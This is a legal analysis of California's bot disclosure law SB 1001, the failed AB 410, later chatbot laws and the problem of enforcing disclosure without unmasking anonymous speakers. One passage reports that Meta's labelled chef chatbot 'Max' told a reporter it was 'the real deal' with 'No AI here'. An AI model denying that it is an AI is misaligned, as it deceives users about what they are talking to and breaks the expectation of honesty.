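In February 2025 Assemblymember Lori Wilson introduced AB 410, which would have turned SB 1001 into something close to the blanket disclosure law that Lamo and Calo tested. The last of the three versions in CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025), dated 3 April, kept the existing ban and added three duties for anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously. The bot would have to disclose that it was a bot when it first contacted a person, answer truthfully if asked, and not try to mislead anyone about its identity. These duties would have applied whatever the bot's purpose and regardless of any deceit about content. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 for each violation.

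The second and third duties addressed chatbots that carry a label but still deny being AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) quotes WIRED magazine's tests of Meta's celebrity chatbots, which carried a notice that AI generated their messages. When a reporter asked a chef chatbot called Max whether it was an AI, it replied that it was "the real deal" and that there was "No AI here". Meta could argue that the notice was a complete defence under SB 1001, but Max's answer would have violated AB 410.

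By April, AB 410 covered only bots that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, which excluded cartoon characters in video games. The Senate analysis describes the new definition as covering accounts whose output comes substantially from generative AI. Under that wording, a simple scripted bot would no longer have counted as a bot even for the existing ban, so AB 410 might have legalised some of the cruder deceptions that SB 1001 forbids.

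EFF objected that a disclosure rule for harmless bots served no significant interest. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that people have an important interest in knowing whether they are talking to a machine in virtually any setting where they might mistake one for a person. Lamo and Calo found such a general justification difficult to imagine in 2019, but it is more plausible now that chatbots can hold long, convincing conversations. However, the committee's most persuasive examples were specific, such as bots posing as therapists and cloned voices used to defraud older people, and Lamo and Calo would presumably say that these call for specific laws.

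The committee also argued that the bill was neutral because a bot could discuss anything as long as it disclosed that it was a bot. This neutrality was an advantage over SB 1001, since California could have tried to defend the new duties under the more lenient test for rules about the manner of speaking. But the duties would have had trouble meeting the rest of that test, because they also covered artists whose work depends on doubt and researchers whose experiments depend on disguise. A law limited to certain subjects fits the harm better but faces a stricter test.

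The committee quoted *Citizens United v. Schneiderman*, a 2018 decision of the federal appeals court in New York, to support its claim that courts routinely uphold disclosure rules. That case concerned donor lists that charities filed with the state, not statements to an audience. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a similar California requirement, so the quotation is weak support.

Oakland Privacy, a local civil liberties group, opposed the bill and defended the 2018 law's limits as "well-considered". One of its members had built a bot that posted an alert whenever surveillance technology appeared on a Bay Area council's agenda. The bot never hid that it was automated, but the group thought others might have good reasons to do so, such as protecting whistleblowers. The group was open to extending the law to other kinds of deception.

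The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 13 to 0. The Senate Appropriations Committee, whose staff had warned of potentially significant court costs, held the bill in committee on 29 August, and CalMatters lists no later action. The legislative session ended on 31 August 2026, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), so the bill has almost certainly lapsed and SB 1001 keeps its original scope.

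California has instead added rules for particular kinds of bots, much as Lamo and Calo's second recommendation proposed. A 2025 law, SB 243, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are artificial. The law firm O'Melveny notes that it excludes bots used only for customer service. The governor approved a separate law for customer service bots on 28 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026). *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reports that this law requires companies to disclose when a customer service representative is a chatbot. From January 2027, it applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Faisal (2026) in *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*.

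The furniture retailer with the truthful sales assistant probably does not violate SB 1001, but it may well violate the new law, AB 1609, if it is large enough. AB 1609 compels speech in the ordinary sense, because the company must disclose that the assistant is a bot even if it deceives nobody about its goods. The law also applies only to commerce, where *Zauderer* gives the state its best chance of defending a disclosure requirement.

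## Can the law be enforced without exposing anonymous people?

Lamo and Calo warn that enforcing a narrow disclosure law could violate people's right to speak anonymously, even if the law is constitutional as written. A label reveals only that an account is automated, but an investigation may reveal who runs the account, and that person may never have used a bot.

### The right to speak anonymously

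In *Talley v. California* (1960), the US Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that banned handbills unless they carried their issuer's name and address. The Court reasoned that persecuted groups have sometimes had to criticise their oppressors anonymously or not at all. Two years earlier it had refused to let Alabama obtain the membership list of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, because exposed members had faced threats and economic harm.

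*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) extended the protection to people with less to fear from being identified. Ohio had fined Margaret McIntyre for distributing unsigned leaflets against a school tax, and the Court struck down the state's ban on anonymous campaign literature. Lamo and Calo follow the legal scholar Margot Kaminski in reading the decision to protect an author's choice to remain anonymous, whatever the reason. A law that removes anonymity from core political speech must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

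Elections sometimes give the state an interest strong enough to justify disclosing people's names. In *John Doe No. 1 v. Reed* (2010), the Court let Washington State release the names of people who had signed referendum petitions, because disclosure helped protect the integrity of the vote. Lamo and Calo admit that there is little difference between signing a petition and signing a pamphlet. Several justices in *Reed* thought the petition and pamphlet cases should have had the same outcome, though they disagreed about what it should be.

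Lawsuits are the other main exception. Someone who sues an unknown online speaker, usually for defamation, needs a court's help to learn the speaker's name. Many courts use a version of the test from *Dendrite v. Doe*, a 2001 New Jersey decision. The plaintiff must first notify the speaker, allow time for an objection, and identify the exact statements at issue. The plaintiff must then produce prima facie evidence for every element of the claim, meaning enough to support the claim if nobody rebuts the evidence. Finally, the court weighs the risk of unmasking the speaker against the harm to the plaintiff.

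Witnesses get less protection. In 2017 a federal appeals court allowed a grand jury investigating fraud to obtain the identities of people who had anonymously reviewed their employer on Glassdoor.

### The politician and the suspected bot

Lamo and Calo imagine a Twitter account that posts eccentric criticism of local politicians. A politician running for re-election notices that the account keeps answering his followers with variations on the same attack on his record. He suspects that it is a bot and refers it to a local prosecutor under a law that requires bots to identify themselves in election-related speech.

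The prosecutor can investigate only by pursuing whoever runs the account. If the account is a bot, Twitter will have to name its operator so that the prosecutor can bring charges. If a retired teacher types every post, the teacher will have to come forward and prove it. No accepted procedure lets people prove they are human without revealing who they are, so Lamo and Calo assume that virtually every case will involve unmasking. The politician could therefore learn his critic's name even if he was wrong to suspect a bot.

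EFF (2018) made a related point in its 21 May letter to Hertzberg, but it was worried about the people who run bots. The innocent human Lamo and Calo describe has a stronger complaint, because the law was never meant to apply to her. Calo repeated the argument in a press article excerpted on Stanford CIS's *How Bots Could Hack Your Health*, saying that someone might have to claim an account to prove that no bot ran it.

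In note 226, Lamo and Calo apply the objection to SB 1001, correctly observing that the law specifies no procedure for verifying that an account is human without unmasking its owner. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* describes the offence and the form a disclosure must take, but not how to establish whether an account is a bot.

### How well the objection fits the enacted law

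The politician's complaint would probably fail under SB 1001 before anyone had to identify who runs the account. The law covers only knowing deception about the content of a message, and eccentric opinions about a politician's record don't qualify, whether a person or a program posts them. A prosecutor who follows the statute would have no reason to ask who runs the account unless it had posted a factual claim that looked like a deliberate lie.

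SB 1001's requirement that a bot's user acted with knowledge and intent makes unmasking harder to avoid. A prosecutor might show from posting patterns that an account is automated, but she can hardly show what its user knew and intended without finding out who the user is. The requirement means that SB 1001 exposes fewer people to investigation than Lamo and Calo suggest, but it also gives prosecutors more reason to identify them.

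The accused person would not formally have to prove anything. The state would have to show that the account met the definition of a bot, and the law does not include the presumption of intent that was in the April 2018 version of the bill. In practice, someone facing a subpoena may still feel that giving her name is the quickest way to end the matter.

Lamo and Calo describe the *Dendrite* test but do not apply it to their own example. If a court applied it there, the prosecutor would have to notify the account's owner and present evidence of automation, deceit and an attempt to influence a vote before Twitter identified the owner. The owner could object through a lawyer while remaining anonymous. Courts also let some people litigate under pseudonyms, taking into account the risk of retaliation and whether the case challenges government activity. These protections would keep many weak cases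 from exposing anyone.

The *Dendrite* test and pseudonyms in court papers don't fully protect anonymous people. Courts developed the test for private plaintiffs, and a prosecutor might argue that a looser standard applies to a prosecutor's investigative powers. A pseudonym also does little to protect a critic of local officials if the prosecutor is one of those officials and knows the critic's name.

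Lamo and Calo overstate their case when they write that no proposal had described how a disclosure rule would be enforced. The early versions of SB 1001 described enforcement through duties on platforms, and the article cites the text of 14 March in a footnote. They are right about the narrower point that no version of the bill gave a person accused of being a bot a way to prove she was human, anonymously or otherwise.

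The legislature came closest to fixing this in June 2018, when Assembly staff suggested safeguards for accused users, but legislators instead deleted the whole procedure for reporting bots to platforms. EFF had good reason to fear false reports, since opponents of vaccination had already abused Facebook's reporting system to silence their critics. Deleting the procedure removed that risk from the bill, but people can still make false accusations to a prosecutor, and the law has no comparable safeguards for the accused.

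### Could people prove that they are human anonymously?

Lamo and Calo consider several ways to protect anonymous speakers. A platform could certify that an account belongs to a human without using the person's real name, or it could detect and label bots itself. A trusted third party could let a person attest that she is the speaker behind an account accused of being a bot, an idea they credit to the law professor Michael Froomkin. They note that none of these systems existed when they wrote, and that a voluntary one would not bind the authorities, so a prosecutor could disregard Twitter's assurance and keep investigating until she learned the speaker's name.

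Lamo and Calo's third recommendation is therefore that governments create a constitutional way for people to show they have complied without giving up their anonymity. It could include verification by a platform or another third party, or penalties for trying to silence people by falsely reporting them as bots.

Penalties would deter some malicious reports, but they would not protect the critic in the example. The politician may sincerely believe she is a bot. Even if he is lying, nobody can punish him for a false report without first establishing that she is human, and the penalty was supposed to spare her from having to prove that.

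Lamo and Calo acknowledged that in 2019 a person suspected of being a bot could usually show she was human by holding a conversation. They expected this to become less reliable, and it has. Staff of the California Legislature's Assembly privacy committee wrote in 2025 that only five years earlier it would have seemed absurd to think a chatbot could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human. EFF had pointed out in 2018 that such tests also fail against what it called a "centaur", a human and a machine running an account together, because the human can step in to answer the questions.

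Platforms' ordinary checks are not anonymous either. Anscombe, Sheridan and Brooks, three lawyers at Steptoe & Johnson, report in *No Bots About It* (2018) that Twitter could require a suspected account to verify a phone number or email address. Verification creates a record that a prosecutor can demand.

Better technology now supplies the anonymity that Lamo and Calo found missing in 2019. World ID, for example, scans a person's irises and then lets her prove to a website that she is a unique human without giving her name. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

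But a credential shows only that a human holds it, while SB 1001's test is whether all or substantially all of an account's posts are "not the result of a person". That person could verify an account and then hand it over to software. The credential also would not settle whether posts that a language model drafts and a person approves are the result of a person.

SB 1001 also gives no legal effect to a credential that anonymously proves its holder is a person. The legislature could make the credential presumptive evidence that a human runs the account, and the state would have to rebut that presumption before seeking the account holder's name. This would protect most innocent people, but it would also help dishonest operators, who could easily obtain credentials. Without such a rule, a prosecutor may decide to drop a case because of the credential but is not required to.

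### Who can bring a case?

SB 1001 does not name an enforcer or set a penalty. In *Siri*, a note from October 2018, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected the Attorney General, and perhaps district and city attorneys, to enforce it under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law forbids any "unlawful" business practice, so officials can use it to sue over violations of other statutes. The Supreme Court of California has allowed a district attorney to use it against violations of the state's Mobilehome Parks Act, although that act did not authorise him to prosecute. The court relied in part on an earlier case in which a district attorney had used the Unfair Competition Law against sellers of whale meat.

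The maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 17206*. If a court counted every deceptive message separately, 400 messages could cost an operator $1 million. The legislature did not expect many cases. An Assembly committee estimated that investigations and prosecutions would cost the state's Department of Justice tens of thousands of dollars, according to ABTL's guide, which equates that to less than one full-time lawyer a year.

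Commentators disagree about whether individuals can sue directly under SB 1001. AdExchanger's *California's Anti-Bot Law Raises The Stakes For The Use Of AI Influencers*, a trade press article, warns marketers about the law's "private right of action". Davis Wright Tremaine says there is none, and Anscombe and colleagues find none expressed in the text. ABTL's guide explains why a court would probably agree with them. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the California Supreme Court looked for evidence that the legislature intended to create such a right, and neither SB 1001's text nor its history contains any. The National Law Review notes that California's 2025 law on companion chatbots does have a private right of action.

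Individuals may still be able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which could be what AdExchanger meant. To do so, they must have lost money or property, as the California Legislature's Senate Judiciary staff explained in 2018. They can seek restitution and a court order to stop the practice, but not damages or civil penalties, according to the California Attorney General's *Elder Abuse Laws*. A customer who bought a sofa because an undisclosed bot lied about it might get her money back. A voter who believed a bot's lie about a ballot measure has usually lost no money, so she probably cannot sue.

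Private suits create an unmasking risk that Lamo and Calo's example does not cover. A shop that loses customers to an anonymous account praising its rival could sue the unknown owner, allege that the account is a deceptive bot and ask a court for the name. The *Dendrite* test, designed for this kind of case, would matter a good deal because courts, Anscombe and colleagues warn, often hesitate to dismiss claims of deception and intent early.

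The election half of SB 1001 may be much harder to enforce. In *O'Connor v. Superior Court of Kern County* (1986), a California appeals court held that the state's consumer protection statutes do not apply to election campaigning. A state assemblyman had sued his opponent and her consultants over a mailer that he said attributed invented quotations to prominent politicians. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Region* (1986), the court did not want judges deciding whether campaign statements were fair.

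A consultant who used a bot to lie about a ballot measure could cite *O'Connor* to argue that the Unfair Competition Law does not cover him. The state could reply that the case predates SB 1001, which expressly forbids certain deception of voters, and that a court should not leave half of a statute without a remedy. The question is unsettled. If the consultant is right, the prosecutor in Lamo and Calo's example has no obvious way to seek a penalty. Lamo and Calo's objection would then be weakest in practice for the political speech they most wanted to protect.

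The failed bill AB 410 would have removed much of this doubt by expressly authorising the Attorney General and local government lawyers to sue. The California Senate's analysis of the bill mentions no case brought under the existing law. There is no known public enforcement action or court decision under SB 1001 since it took effect in July 2019. Some may exist, since trial court filings can be hard to find and officials sometimes settle without suing.

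### Labels that make bots easier to block

Lamo and Calo's fourth recommendation is that governments acknowledge the possible consequences of officially separating bot speech from other speech. If every bot carries a label, a platform could ban them all to avoid disputes about who is human, or users could demand a setting that hides them. A foreign government could order a platform to block all labelled accounts because some of them criticise it, and the labels required by American law would make those accounts easy to find. Lamo and Calo concede that courts may not see any of this as a First Amendment violation, since private companies or foreign states would be doing the blocking.

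The concern is serious for a blanket disclosure law but much weaker for SB 1001. Poetry bots and bots that mock a foreign president would rarely need a label under California's law, so blocking every labelled account would not affect most of the speech that Lamo and Calo want to protect.

Companies may label more bots than the law requires, out of caution. Anscombe and colleagues advise retailers that a clear disclosure could help them avoid lawsuits even where customers are unlikely to be deceived. But those labels would mostly go on sales and customer service bots. Platforms may also not want to ban bots outright, because bots make up a large share of some platforms' monthly active users, according to Stricklin's *Social Media Bots* (2020), a study for the research organisation CNA.
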